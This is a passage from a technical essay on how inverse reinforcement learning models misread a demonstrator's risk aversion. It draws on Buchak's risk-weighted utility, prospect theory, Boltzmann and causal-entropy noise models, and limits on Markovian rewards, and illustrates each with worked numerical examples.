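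Suppose the demonstrator has the risk function r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally. The gamble gives her an 80 per cent chance of $130 and otherwise pays $0. It is worth 0.8² × 130 = 83.2 to her, so she takes the sure $100. In Buchak's example, a job at a risky start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and a dull but stable job has 4. For someone with the same risk function, the start-up is worth only 3.10.

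Prospect theory uses similar mathematics, but Buchak does not think the demonstrator has misjudged the odds. She knows that she would win 80 per cent of the time, but she cares more about what she is guaranteed than about what she might gain on top of it. Buchak argues that, besides having utilities and probabilities, people must decide how much the worse and better possibilities should count in pursuing what they value, and that weighting them by their probabilities is only one way to do that. If Buchak is right, a learner should copy the demonstrator's risk function along with her utilities.

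Buchak also proves that this restricted family of planners is identifiable. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms weaker than those of expected utility theory, they determine a unique probability function and risk function, and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

A single choice is not enough, however. When a gamble pays either one prize or nothing, a person with r(p) = p² and linear utility chooses exactly as a risk-neutral planner with square-root utility would, because p²x is greater than y whenever p√x is greater than √y. Their choices can differ when the gamble is an even chance of $64 or $144, which has the same expected value as the original gamble, $104. For the planner, its expected utility is (8 + 12)/2 = 10, the same as a sure $100. For the person with r(p) = p², Buchak's formula gives it a value of 64 + 0.25 × 80 = $84. If the alternative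 is a sure $90, the planner therefore takes the gamble, while the other person takes the $90.

Observations like this can distinguish a curved utility from a risk function, but they cannot show that the person wants a learner to respect the risk function. Someone who wants to maximise expected utility, but treats an 80 per cent chance as if it were 64 per cent, would make the same choices. Buchak allows that utilities, probabilities and the risk function may just restate a person's preferences, without being psychologically real.

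### Choices that no utility function explains

The orthodox view also has difficulty with some common preferences that do not fit any utility function for money. The best-known case is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. No utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million make both preferences consistent with expected utility.

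Buchak's formula can accommodate both preferences. With r(p) = p² and square-root utility, the 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth about 22, and the 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth about 12. The sure million is worth 1,000, and the gamble that might pay nothing is worth about 992.

Defenders of expected utility can call one of the preferences a mistake, or they can describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million brings regret, so it may be worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. With regret included, the choices no longer conflict with the theory. Both responses keep the planner risk-neutral, but a learner should remove the preference if it is a mistake and copy it if it is a wish to avoid regret.

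Critics worry that this kind of redescription makes the theory trivial. If a researcher may add whatever feelings are needed, a risk-neutral planner can account for any choice, and the learner again faces the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. According to the review of *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Buchak rejects redescription and prefers to give up expected utility theory.

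Buchak's alternative also has a drawback, since a person who follows it may not stick to her plans. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² and square-root utility has an 89 per cent chance of winning $1 million in a draw. If she doesn't win, she chooses between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, she prefers a plan to take the sure million, because choosing between the two plans is the second Allais choice in a different form. But if she loses the draw, the gamble is worth about 1,848 to her and the million 1,000, so she now prefers to gamble. Buchak argues that none of the standard arguments for expected utility as the only rational rule succeeds. Even if Buchak is right, a learner acting for this person would have to decide whether to follow her plan or her later preference.

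### Correcting the demonstrator's choices

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, are more willing to call risk attitudes mistakes. They accept expected utility as the standard for good decisions but not as a description of how people answer questions about gambles. For example, a physician may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments. If the answers conflict with expected utility, the best remedy is to interview the patient again. When that is impossible, they propose that the physician fit prospect theory to the answers, keep the utilities, remove loss aversion, and replace the distorted probabilities with the true ones.

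Suppose the demonstrator says that a sure $83.20 would be as good to her as an 80 per cent chance of $130. An analyst who assumes expected utility would infer that her utility is the square root of the amount, since √83.2 = 0.8 × √130. An analyst who instead estimates that she gives the 80 per cent chance a decision weight of 0.64, and corrects for this, would infer that she values every dollar equally. At the true probability of 80 per cent, the gamble would then be worth $104, so this analyst would choose it for her over the sure $83.20.

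The table compares what three learners would do on behalf of a demonstrator with linear utility and r(p) = p². The orthodox learner has seen her choose only between sure sums and single-prize gambles, so it has inferred square-root utility.

| View | What the learner copies | $100 or an 80% chance of $130 | $90 or an even chance of $64 or $144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox expected utility | Square-root utility | $100 | Gamble |
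| Buchak | Linear utility and the risk function | $100 | $90 |
| Bleichrodt and colleagues | Linear utility only | Gamble | Gamble |

The correction has some experimental support. One standard way to measure a person's utility is to find the sure outcome they consider as good as a given gamble. Another is to find the probability at which they consider a gamble as good as a given sure outcome. Without the correction, the two methods give different utilities for the same person, but Bleichrodt and colleagues found that the correction removed the discrepancy. This is a good reason to think that the distortion comes from how people respond to gambles, not from how much they value the outcomes. It is a weaker reason to discard the distortion when choosing for them, because the same discrepancy could arise if people have a real concern about risk that utility leaves out.

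Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that nobody has identified the error that such a correction removes. In prospect theory, the Allais choices arise because the step from a 99 per cent chance to certainty gets much more weight than the step from 10 to 11 per cent. In Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function with γ = 0.61, the two steps get weights of about 0.088 and 0.009. But people who face these choices have just been told the probabilities, and if asked how likely a 1 per cent outcome was, they would presumably say 1 per cent. Acting as if they held false beliefs does not mean that they hold them.

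Infante and colleagues argue that the correction assumes an "inner rational agent", a part of each person that has consistent preferences but is kept from acting on them by faulty psychology. They doubt that this agent exists, because even someone with perfect memory, self-control and calculating ability might have no reason to rank two options one way or the other.

The statistician Leonard Savage at first made the usual Allais choices, even though they conflicted with his own axioms. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, decided he preferred the sure prize in both cases, and changed one of his answers. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they also see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict, since he could have changed the other answer instead.

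They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for an identical energy supply. Choosing $100 over the riskless mirror of the demonstrator's gamble would be another. On almost any view, a learner can correct such choices. But $100 and an 80 per cent chance of $130 have no objective ranking of this kind.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting people's choices without assuming an inner rational agent. It relies on structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together but not a hidden process of perfect reasoning. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone does not determine which attitude to change. A researcher could reconcile the demonstrator's caution with expected utility either by giving her a curved utility function or by treating her safe choices as mistakes and taking the gamble for her.

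Bleichrodt and colleagues concede that it is controversial whether people have true underlying preferences, but defend their assumptions as the best available when someone has to decide from poor data. Infante and colleagues find this more modest defence easier to accept. A physician who believes in expected utility may need to adjust a patient's answers to fit the theory before using them, much as a statistician has to assign one address to a person with two homes. A learner built on the same principle would take the gamble because its designers believe in expected utility, and they could not claim to have discovered that the demonstrator really wanted it.

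## Where risk aversion goes when the model leaves it out

Skalse and Abate point out that most IRL work assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator, although people are often sensitive to risk. When a learner that makes this assumption fits its model to a cautious person's choices, her caution has to affect one of the parameters it can adjust. With a Boltzmann likelihood, these are beta and the reward. Which one her caution affects depends mainly on whether the learner already knows the reward.

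### Known rewards: caution becomes randomness

Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator's reward is the money and only has to estimate beta. She took a sure $100 over an 80 per cent chance of $130 in 75 of 100 trials. The gamble is worth $4 more on average, so the model gives the sure amount a probability of

P($100) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 · beta)),

where beta is measured per dollar. This probability is one half at beta = 0 and falls as beta grows. The best fit is therefore beta = 0, which describes someone who chooses at random.

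The Boltzmann model fits the record poorly. Its log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the whole record, is 100 × ln 0.5 ≈ −69.3. A model that predicted 75 per cent would score 75 × ln 0.75 + 25 × ln 0.25 ≈ −56.2. The difference of about 13 makes the record about 480,000 times less probable under the Boltzmann model. Only a negative beta, of about −0.27 per dollar, would match the record, and it would describe someone who prefers less money to more.

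*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes another common noise model, an alternative to beta in which people err with the same probability on every question. If the demonstrator picks at random with probability e and otherwise takes the gamble, she takes the $100 with probability e/2, which is again at most one half.

A learner that checked its fit would notice the problem here, because a fair coin has less than a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads at least 75 times in 100 flips. With less data, the learner could easily miss the problem. The shortfall in log-likelihood is only 0.13 per choice, so for 12 choices, nine of them safe, the factor of 480,000 shrinks to about five.

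Beta is also less likely to fall to zero when the record includes choices without risk. Suppose the demonstrator also chooses 100 times between a sure $100 and a sure $104, and takes the $104 in 95 of them. Fitted to these choices alone, beta would be about 0.74 per dollar. The Boltzmann model treats the two kinds of choice as identical, since the difference in expected reward is $4 in both. She took the better option in 95 + 25 = 120 of 200 trials, so the fitted beta is ln(1.5)/4, or about 0.10. The model then predicts that she will take the better option 60 per cent of the time in both cases, but the true figures are 95 per cent without risk and 25 per cent with it. A beta of 0.10 doesn't look unusual, but a learner that relied on it would give too little weight to her choices between sure amounts.

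In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) propose a different reading of a low beta. The robot estimates beta together with the person's objective, and treats beta as a measure of how well the objectives it considers explain what the person does. In one example, someone pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. None of the objectives the robot considers includes distance from the table, so none explains the push, and beta is low for all of them. The robot can then treat the push as something it doesn't understand.

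On this reading, beta = 0 means that a risk-neutral desire for money does not explain the demonstrator's choices. That is correct, and more useful than concluding that she chooses at random. But beta is the same for a careless person and a cautious one. Bobu and colleagues also accept that the warning can fail. If the robot can choose from a wider range of objectives, a wrong one may explain the person's behaviour fairly well, and the robot will mistake the remaining misfit for slight noise.

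### Free rewards: caution becomes taste

This is what happens when the learner has to infer how much the demonstrator values each sum. Choices between gambles do not depend on where a value scale starts or on its unit, as long as beta changes with the unit, so we can set the value of $0 to 0 and the value of $100 to 1. Let x be the value of $130. If she were risk-neutral about money, x would be 1.3. The model matches the record exactly when the odds of the safe choice are three to one:

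beta × (1 − 0.8x) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

This equation has two unknowns and infinitely many solutions. The table gives some of them, along with the chance of winning $130 at which each fitted model predicts she would be indifferent between the gamble and the sure $100.

| Beta | Value of $130 (x) | Chance of $130 that matches a sure $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.021 | 98% |
| 10 | 1.113 | 90% |
| 12.5 | 1.140 | 88% |
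| 20 | 1.181 | 85% |
| 100 | 1.236 | 81% |

All five rows fit the record perfectly, with the maximum log-likelihood of −56.2. The row with beta = 12.5 describes the person who values money by its square root. In every row, the learner infers that an extra $30 on top of $100 matters little to her, so it attributes her caution to taste. It would conclude that the gamble is the worse option for her and decline it on her behalf.

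The rows imply different degrees of risk aversion. A chooser with a high beta is very reliable, so if she takes the safe option only three times out of four, she must value the two options almost equally. Her risk aversion is therefore mild. With a lower beta, the learner has to infer a larger difference in value, and so stronger risk aversion, to explain the same proportion. If beta is below about 5.5, the equation holds only if she values $130 less than $100.

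Fixing beta in advance does not remove the ambiguity. A learner that sets beta to 1 can assign $100 a reward of 10 or 20 instead of 1, which reproduces the rows for beta = 10 and beta = 20 in different units. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that researchers need a calibration reward to identify beta. Choices between other gambles could also narrow the solutions.

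However, calibration, in which people pursue a stated reward, can determine where the caution goes. If the calibration task were the choice between $100 and the gamble, with dollars as the stated reward, the fitted beta would be 0. Ghosal and colleagues show that a learner with beta = 0 and a uniform prior over rewards keeps that prior whatever the person chooses. One risky calibration task could therefore stop the learner from learning anything later.

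If the calibration task instead involved only sure amounts, a careful person would get a high beta, and the learner would attribute her caution in later gambles to the reward. With a calibrated beta of 20, the learner would infer that x = 1.181. Both procedures are sensible for a risk-neutral demonstrator, but for a cautious one they lead to opposite conclusions about whether her safe choices reveal anything about her reward.

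Other biases also end up in the inferred reward. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because she can't see the one at the top. A Boltzmann learner infers that the bottom reward must be nearly as good as the top one or better, since a far-sighted person would otherwise have gone up. The paper's simulations compared learners that knew the type of bias with a learner that always assumed the Boltzmann model with beta = 10. Assuming the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than the differences between biases did.

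### Several steps with one reward per step

A learner with enough freedom can fit choices in a longer task just as well. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the version of the Boltzmann model in which the agent gets a bonus for randomising. Take any policy that gives every action in every state a probability π(a|s) above zero. They prove that, for any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces this policy and has v as its value function:

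R(s, a) = (1/beta) · ln π(a|s) + v(s) − δ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · v(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and δ is the discount factor. The first term makes frequent actions more attractive, and the other two terms cancel the effect of future rewards. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k numbers, but the policy determines only n × (k − 1) of them, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The remaining n numbers are the values v(s), which the learner can choose freely.

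The theorem applies even if the policy comes from someone who is not risk-neutral. Suppose a cautious driver takes the slow but reliable road at a junction nine times out of ten. Some reward function reproduces that proportion exactly, for instance one that includes a dislike of the other road. The perfect fit gives no sign that anything is missing from the model.

The theorem covers only demonstrators whose choices depend on the current state alone. A risk-averse person may also consider what she has already earned, as in the choice that Lazzati and Metelli describe between a sure €50 and a gamble on €150. Suppose she reaches this choice equally often with €1,000 and with nothing, and she always gambles when she has the €1,000 and never gambles otherwise. Her choices involve no randomness, but a learner that ignores her earnings records an even split and infers that she is indifferent or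 choosing at random. It therefore treats her risk attitude as noise, even though it can choose any reward.

The learner could avoid this by including the demonstrator's earnings so far in the state. Lazzati and Metelli warn that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, though rounding each reward to a grid keeps that number manageable. Ordinary IRL methods don't include earnings in the state or round rewards.

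### Why step rewards cannot represent the usual kinds of risk aversion

Even if the learner knew exactly how the demonstrator feels about risk, a standard reward function might be unable to represent this. Suppose she cares about the square root of her total winnings. A first payment of $100 is then worth √100 = 10. A second $100 raises the value of her total to √200 ≈ 14.1, so it adds only 4.1. A standard reward function gives the same number whenever the same action occurs in the same state, so two identical payments must together be worth twice the first, which here is 20 instead of 14.1.

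Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general theorem about this. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions. Let R₁ and R₂ be two reward functions, and let G₁ and G₂ be the returns they give to each trajectory. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the two returns rank all trajectories identically, then

G₁ = b · G₂ + a

for some constants a and b, with b above zero. In other words, the only way to change a return without changing the ranking is to rescale it and shift it.

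Their proof is geometric, but a simple example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that, under R₁, action H earns 10 each time, L earns 0 and C earns 4. A trajectory that spends 40 per cent of its discounted time on H and the rest on L has the same return as one that repeats C forever. If R₂ ranks all trajectories the same way as R₁, it must also give these two equal returns. If L earns 0 under R₂ as well, C must earn exactly 40 per cent of what H earns. The same argument applies to every other action, so R₂ cannot be a nonlinear function of R₁.

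The argument requires a trajectory with exactly the right mixture of H and L. When the discount factor is 0.5 or more, every possible mixture has a sequence of the two actions that produces it, much as every number between 0 and 1 can be written in binary as a sequence of zeros and ones. With a discount factor of 0.4, the first step accounts for 60 per cent of the total weight, so a half-and-half mixture is impossible. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the theorem also holds below 0.5, but this matters little in practice because researchers typically use 0.9 or more.

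The theorem implies that no step-by-step reward can express the usual risk-averse utilities if the returns vary at all. For example, a return G₂ = √G₁ would rank all trajectories exactly as G₁ does, because a larger return has a larger square root. By the theorem, G₂ would then have to be a straight-line function of G₁, and the square root isn't one. Skalse and Abate apply the same reasoning to constant absolute risk aversion, constant relative risk aversion (including the logarithm), and quadratic utility over the range where it increases.

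If a designer takes the square root of each payment instead of the total, the ranking changes even when there is no risk. Two payments of $50 would be worth 2 × √50 ≈ 14.1 and a single payment of $100 only 10, although the total is the same. The resulting agent prefers to spread its income over time, which is different from being cautious about the total.

There is an exception when the state reveals everything that has happened so far. In a tree-shaped problem, only one path leads to each state, and nothing happens after the path ends. The second $100 then arrives in a different state from the first, so the designer can make it worth 4.1 instead of 10. The designer can represent any utility of the total by giving each payment a reward equal to the utility it adds, adjusted for discounting. A single choice between $100 and a gamble is a very small tree, which is why a curved reward could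 fit the demonstrator's record perfectly.

Skalse and Abate do not think the exception helps much. To build such a reward, the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to work without. The reward would also not produce the same behaviour in another environment. The first objection is weaker for IRL, where the learner often already has a model of the environment, but the second applies in full if the learner will use the inferred reward in other environments.

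In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) ask which preferences a sum of rewards can represent. If a person's preferences about the future do not depend on the past, her utility at each step is that step's reward plus the utility of the future multiplied by some factor. This reduces to an ordinary sum of rewards only if her preferences meet a stronger restriction.

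Constant absolute risk aversion shows the difference between the two. Without discounting, someone who has just earned g and will earn a further G has a utility proportional to

−exp(−r · (g + G)) = exp(−r · g) × (−exp(−r · G)).

The earlier earnings only multiply the utility of the future by a positive number, so her best action doesn't depend on them, unlike that of the person with €1,000 in her wallet. But that number depends on g, and a standard reward function can't represent it.

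### Reproducing one policy or the whole ranking

Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy of the right type, some reward reproduces it. Skalse and Abate prove that most kinds of risk aversion cannot be represented by any reward. These theorems are compatible because the first is about a single policy in a single environment, while the second is about how good every possible course of action is.

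Reproducing a single policy is a weak requirement. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always takes the same action in a given state is optimal under a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other. Such a reward can make a cautious policy optimal, but it penalizes all deviations equally, even though some matter more than others. A robot would lose one point whether it took a slightly slower road or a very dangerous one.

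The ranking of imperfect policies matters because an agent rarely finds the best policy in a complex task and has to settle for one of them. Someone who wants to maximise the square root of her winnings may consider a small chance of losing everything much worse than a small reduction in her average income. A reward that reproduces only her usual behaviour may score the two equally, or even score the gamble higher.

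For some purposes, none of this is a problem. Skalse and Abate distinguish between imitating a person and finding out what she wants. If a learner only has to copy a driver on the same roads, it can use any reward that leads to similar driving, even one that represents her risk aversion as a dislike of certain junctions. But the reward itself has to be right if the learner is meant to understand her preferences.

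### What goes wrong in a new situation

Predicting someone's choices can also require the right reward. Many different rewards can reproduce the choices a person makes in one set of circumstances, but they may lead to different predictions when the circumstances change. Cao and colleagues connect this to a warning by the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people change how they make decisions when circumstances change, so a model that only describes their old behaviour will mispredict their new behaviour.

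Cao and colleagues also prove that a learner can recover a person's reward, up to a constant, by observing her in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. This helps only if she follows their model. If part of the inferred reward is actually risk aversion, the reward that fits her behavior in one environment may not fit it in the other, because the risks are in different places.

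A curved utility function learned from single gambles transfers well to other single gambles but can fail when winnings add up over several. Suppose the demonstrator has no other money and values her total winnings by their square root. From single choices, a learner correctly infers that $100 is worth 10 to her and $130 about 11.4. It then chooses for her in three rounds between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130, and adds up these values. Taking the $100 each time scores 30, while gambling each time scores 3 × 0.8 × 11.4 ≈ 27.4 on average, so the learner takes the $100. But she would rather gamble all three times, because the square root of her total winnings would then average about 17.40, compared with 17.32 for a sure $300.

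The demonstrator would rather gamble all three times. A sure $300 is worth √300 ≈ 17.32 to her, and the three gambles are worth about 17.40 on average, because a win in one round can make up for a loss in another. Over ten rounds the difference grows, with the gambles worth 32.1 and the sure money 31.6. The learner inferred the value of each sum correctly but got the decision wrong because it applied the square root to each payment instead of the total.

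Probability weighting can make transfer fail even between single gambles. Suppose the demonstrator values every dollar equally but weights probabilities with the function from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), with γ = 0.61. The gamble on $130 is then worth about $79 to her, so she prefers the sure $100. A learner with free rewards explains this choice with one of the curved rewards in the table, all of which make $130 worth less than 1.25 times as much as $100.

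If both chances of winning are divided by four, she chooses between a 25 per cent chance of $100 and a 20 per cent chance of $130. Whichever row of the table the learner uses, both expected rewards shrink to a quarter of what they were, so the difference between them, multiplied by beta, is (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.27. The learner therefore predicts that she will choose the chance of $100 about 57 per cent of the time.

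She actually prefers the 20 per cent chance of $130. She gives the 25 per cent chance of $100 a weight of about 0.291, so it is worth $29.10 to her. She gives the 20 per cent chance of $130 a weight of about 0.261, so it is worth $33.90. With the beta of 0.052 per dollar that fits her original record, she chooses the chance of $130 about 56 per cent of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four made the $100 uncertain and reduced its weight by more than two thirds, while the weight of the $130 fell by only a little over half. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) calls this tendency to underweight merely probable outcomes compared with certain ones the certainty effect.

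The two predicted proportions, 43 and 56 per cent for the chance of $130, are close enough that a learner would need many choices to notice the error. But if the learner acts for her, it will always choose the chance of $100, which is a mistake. If her decision weights are part of what she wants, she prefers the chance of $130. If they are errors that a learner should correct, the chance of $130 is still better, because it is worth $26 on average and the chance of $100 is worth $25.

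A learner that was told her reward is money would treat her caution as randomness. It would predict her behaviour no better than a coin toss in either choice, but when acting for her it would maximise expected dollars and so take the chance of $130 both times. At least by her own standards, that is right in the second choice but wrong in the first, where she usually prefers the sure $100.

Including a risk attitude in the model does not by itself solve the problem of transfer. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, when the learner knows the reward, two utility functions of the total return can explain the same behaviour in one environment but share no optimal policy in another. This can happen even if only the probabilities or only the rewards change. They also prove that observing the demonstrator's optimal policies in every possible environment would determine her utility function uniquely. This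 result assumes that she maximises expected utility, so it would not cover a demonstrator who uses probability weighting.

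## What noise models assume about risk

A noise model can assume an attitude to risk that its users did not intend. The original maximum entropy method assumes that the demonstrator likes gambles, so it makes a risk-neutral person look cautious. The Boltzmann model has a different problem when researchers add a parameter for risk aversion. Raising that parameter beyond a certain point makes the model predict fewer safe choices.

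### How maximum entropy comes to favour gambles

In the 2008 method, the probability of a whole trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward. If chance affects what happens, it also depends on luck. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows what follows from this. For each step, he adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was "optimal", which is true with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. (Subtracting a constant from every reward keeps exp(r) below 1 and changes nothing else.) He then asks which trajectories are likely, given that every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule,

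P(trajectory | all steps optimal) ∝ P(chance events) × exp(total reward).

To get a probability for each action, he works backwards from the last step. Let m(s, a) be the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal if the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and let m(s′) be the same probability from the next state s′ onwards. Then

m(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × E[m(s′)].

Writing Q(s, a) for the logarithm of m(s, a), and V(s′) for the logarithm of m(s′), turns this into

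Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp V(s′)].

The demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q).

An ordinary planner uses E[V(s′)], the average of the next values. The logarithm of the average of their exponentials is higher than this average whenever the values differ, because the exponential gives the best outcomes extra weight. Levine warns that an agent whose Q-function uses this logarithm may take extreme risks for some chance of a high reward.

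Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 for certain and the other gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. With beta = 1, the sure option has a weight of e ≈ 2.72, and the gamble has a weight of ½ + ½e² ≈ 4.19. The model predicts that the demonstrator will gamble with probability 4.19/(4.19 + 2.72) ≈ 0.607. A risk-neutral Boltzmann demonstrator would gamble half the time.

The difference arises because the method applies Bayes' rule to luck as well as to actions. Conditioning on every step being optimal gives a demonstrator who gambled an 88 per cent chance of having won the 2, although the true chance of winning was 50 per cent.

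For other values of beta, the model values a gamble at (1/beta) · ln E[exp(beta × reward)]. Someone with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would give it the same value if her coefficient r were −beta, which makes her risk-seeking. The formula is called the entropic risk measure, and *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers it as a special case of a more general link between optimism and risk-seeking. Beta therefore controls both how reliably the demonstrator chooses and how much she likes risk. At beta = 5, the model predicts she will gamble 98.7 per cent of the time, although both options are worth 1 on average.

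A learner with this model misreads a risk-neutral demonstrator who gambles in 50 of 100 trials. If the learner is given the rewards, only beta = 0 fits, so it infers that she chooses at random. If it instead fixes beta at 1 and infers her utilities, with 0 worth 0 and 1 worth 1, it infers that 2 is worth only ln(2e − 1) ≈ 1.49 to her. This utility function is concave, so she looks risk-averse.

The model does even worse with someone who really is cautious, such as the demonstrator who took the sure $100 in 75 of 100 trials instead of gambling on $130. If u is her utility, the model gives the sure $100 odds of

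exp(beta · u(100)) / [0.8 · exp(beta · u(130)) + 0.2 · exp(beta · u(0))].

As long as she values $130 at least as much as $100, these odds cannot exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. The model therefore predicts at most 56 safe choices in 100, however curved her utility function is. To reproduce 75 safe choices, the learner would have to infer that she prefers $100 to $130.

### How causal entropy removes the effect

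None of this happens if every action leads to a single known state, because then there is nothing to average. For other environments, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proposed a different kind of entropy, called causal entropy.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the actions are, given some information about the states. The usual conditional entropy allows that information to include states that come later. But a demonstrator cannot know whether a gamble will pay off when she takes it, so the outcome cannot influence her choice. Causal entropy therefore conditions each action only on what has happened so far:

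H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁), where the sum runs over the time steps t.

Ziebart and colleagues look for the policy with the highest causal entropy that still reproduces the averages in the demonstrations. They hold the transition probabilities at their true values. The solution is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], with V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), where the sum runs over the available actions.

The model again values a gamble at the plain average of its outcomes. In the example, the gamble has a Q-value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, the same as the sure option, so the model predicts an even split between the two. Levine derives the same equation by replacing exact inference with the best approximation that keeps the true transition probabilities.

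Ziebart and colleagues also prove that their model has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss, when the demonstrator learns each state only as it arrives. The older approach has no such guarantee. Their experiment with a simulated helicopter gives little evidence of how large the improvement is, because it compares the new method with a margin-based one rather than with the 2008 method.

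Causal entropy replaces the assumption that the demonstrator likes risk with the assumption that she is risk-neutral. For a single choice, it reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann model. If her reward is the money, that model cannot predict more than 50 safe choices in 100. To predict more, a researcher has to add a risk attitude explicitly.

### More risk aversion, fewer safe choices

A natural way to do this is to keep the Boltzmann formula and replace expected reward with expected utility, as some of the risk-sensitive IRL models do. Suppose a person chooses between a sure $10 and an even chance of $4 or $16. Her CARA utility function is u(x) = (1 − exp(−r·x))/r, which ranks gambles as the version given earlier does, and beta is 1.

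| Risk aversion (r) | Sure sum she likes as much as the gamble | Utility advantage of the $10 | Predicted probability of taking the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $9.11 | 0.550 | 63.4% |
| 0.1 | $8.30 | 0.682 | 66.4% |
| 0.2 | $7.03 | 0.549 | 63.4% |
| 0.5 | $5.38 | 0.122 | 53.1% |
| 1 | $4.69 | 0.009 | 50.2% |

In money terms, she dislikes the gamble more in each successive row. But when r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the predicted probability that she makes the safe choice falls from 0.664 to 0.531.

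This happens because CARA utility can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, the utilities of $4, $10 and $16 are 1.73, 1.99 and 2.00, so a large difference in money is a small difference in utility. An extra dollar on top of $10 adds about 0.35 to the person's utility at r = 0.1, but only about 0.005 at r = 0.5. Beta multiplies utility, so if it stays at 1 when r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, her choices between amounts of money become much noisier.

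The economist Nathaniel Wilcox drew attention to this problem in 2008 and 2011, using the logit model and gambles over three possible outcomes. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; final version published in 2018) shows that the problem is much more general. Suppose people with low risk aversion prefer one of two gambles and people with high risk aversion prefer the other. With CARA or constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, the predicted probability of choosing the riskier gamble always starts to rise once risk aversion passes some level. This holds for any model that adds independent, identically distributed random shocks to the two utilities, not just the logit.

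One of their examples is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. Under CRRA, a person prefers the sure $5 if her coefficient is above 0.19. The predicted probability that she gambles falls as the coefficient increases to 0.75 and rises after that, and 0.75 is an ordinary estimate for a real person. Multiplying all the payoffs by a large enough factor moves the turning point down towards 0.19.

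This causes two problems for estimation. First, the same proportion of safe choices can correspond to two levels of risk aversion, as the rows for r = 0.05 and r = 0.2 show. Second, the probability of the safe choice in the table peaks at about 66.5 per cent, near r = 0.11. With beta fixed at 1, someone who takes the $10 every time therefore gets an estimate of about r = 0.11, however much she dislikes risk.

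### Rescaling the utilities or randomising the tastes

Wilcox's solution, contextual utility, divides the difference in expected utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes on offer, which are $16 and $4 in the example. As r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the rescaled advantage of the safe $10 grows from 0.146 to 0.453. With a beta of 10, the probability of choosing it rises from 81 to 99 per cent.

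This works for gambles over the same three outcomes when the riskier one is a mean-preserving spread of the safer one (the same average but more variation). It can fail when there are more outcomes. Apesteguia and Ballester give a pair of gambles over five amounts between $0 and $100 for which the probability of choosing the riskier gamble is higher at a CRRA coefficient of 0.9 than at 0.7.

They recommend putting the randomness in the preference instead. In a random parameter model, the person draws a new level of risk aversion for every choice and then picks the better option without error. Raising her average level makes each draw more likely to favour the safer option, so the probability of a safe choice never falls.

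If the demonstrator has no other money and CRRA utility, she prefers the sure $100 whenever her risk-aversion coefficient is above about 0.15. Under a random parameter model, her coefficient was above 0.15 when she made her 75 safe choices and below it when she took her 25 gambles. In that case, the gambles were not mistakes, and a learner that always took the $100 for her would sometimes go against what she wanted at that moment.

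A person in this model never chooses an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion, such as $5 when $10 is available. Real people sometimes do, so Apesteguia and Ballester add a small probability of picking the wrong option by accident.

They fitted both kinds of model to 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults, using a different experiment from the one Andersson and colleagues analysed. The estimated CRRA coefficient was 0.66 with the logit model and 0.75 with the random parameter model. Among the fifth of participants who chose most cautiously, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87, a wider gap, as the theory predicts. The comparison shows that the choice of noise model affects the estimates, but it doesn't show that the higher ones are right, because nobody knows these people's true risk aversion.

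### Whether the criticism goes too far

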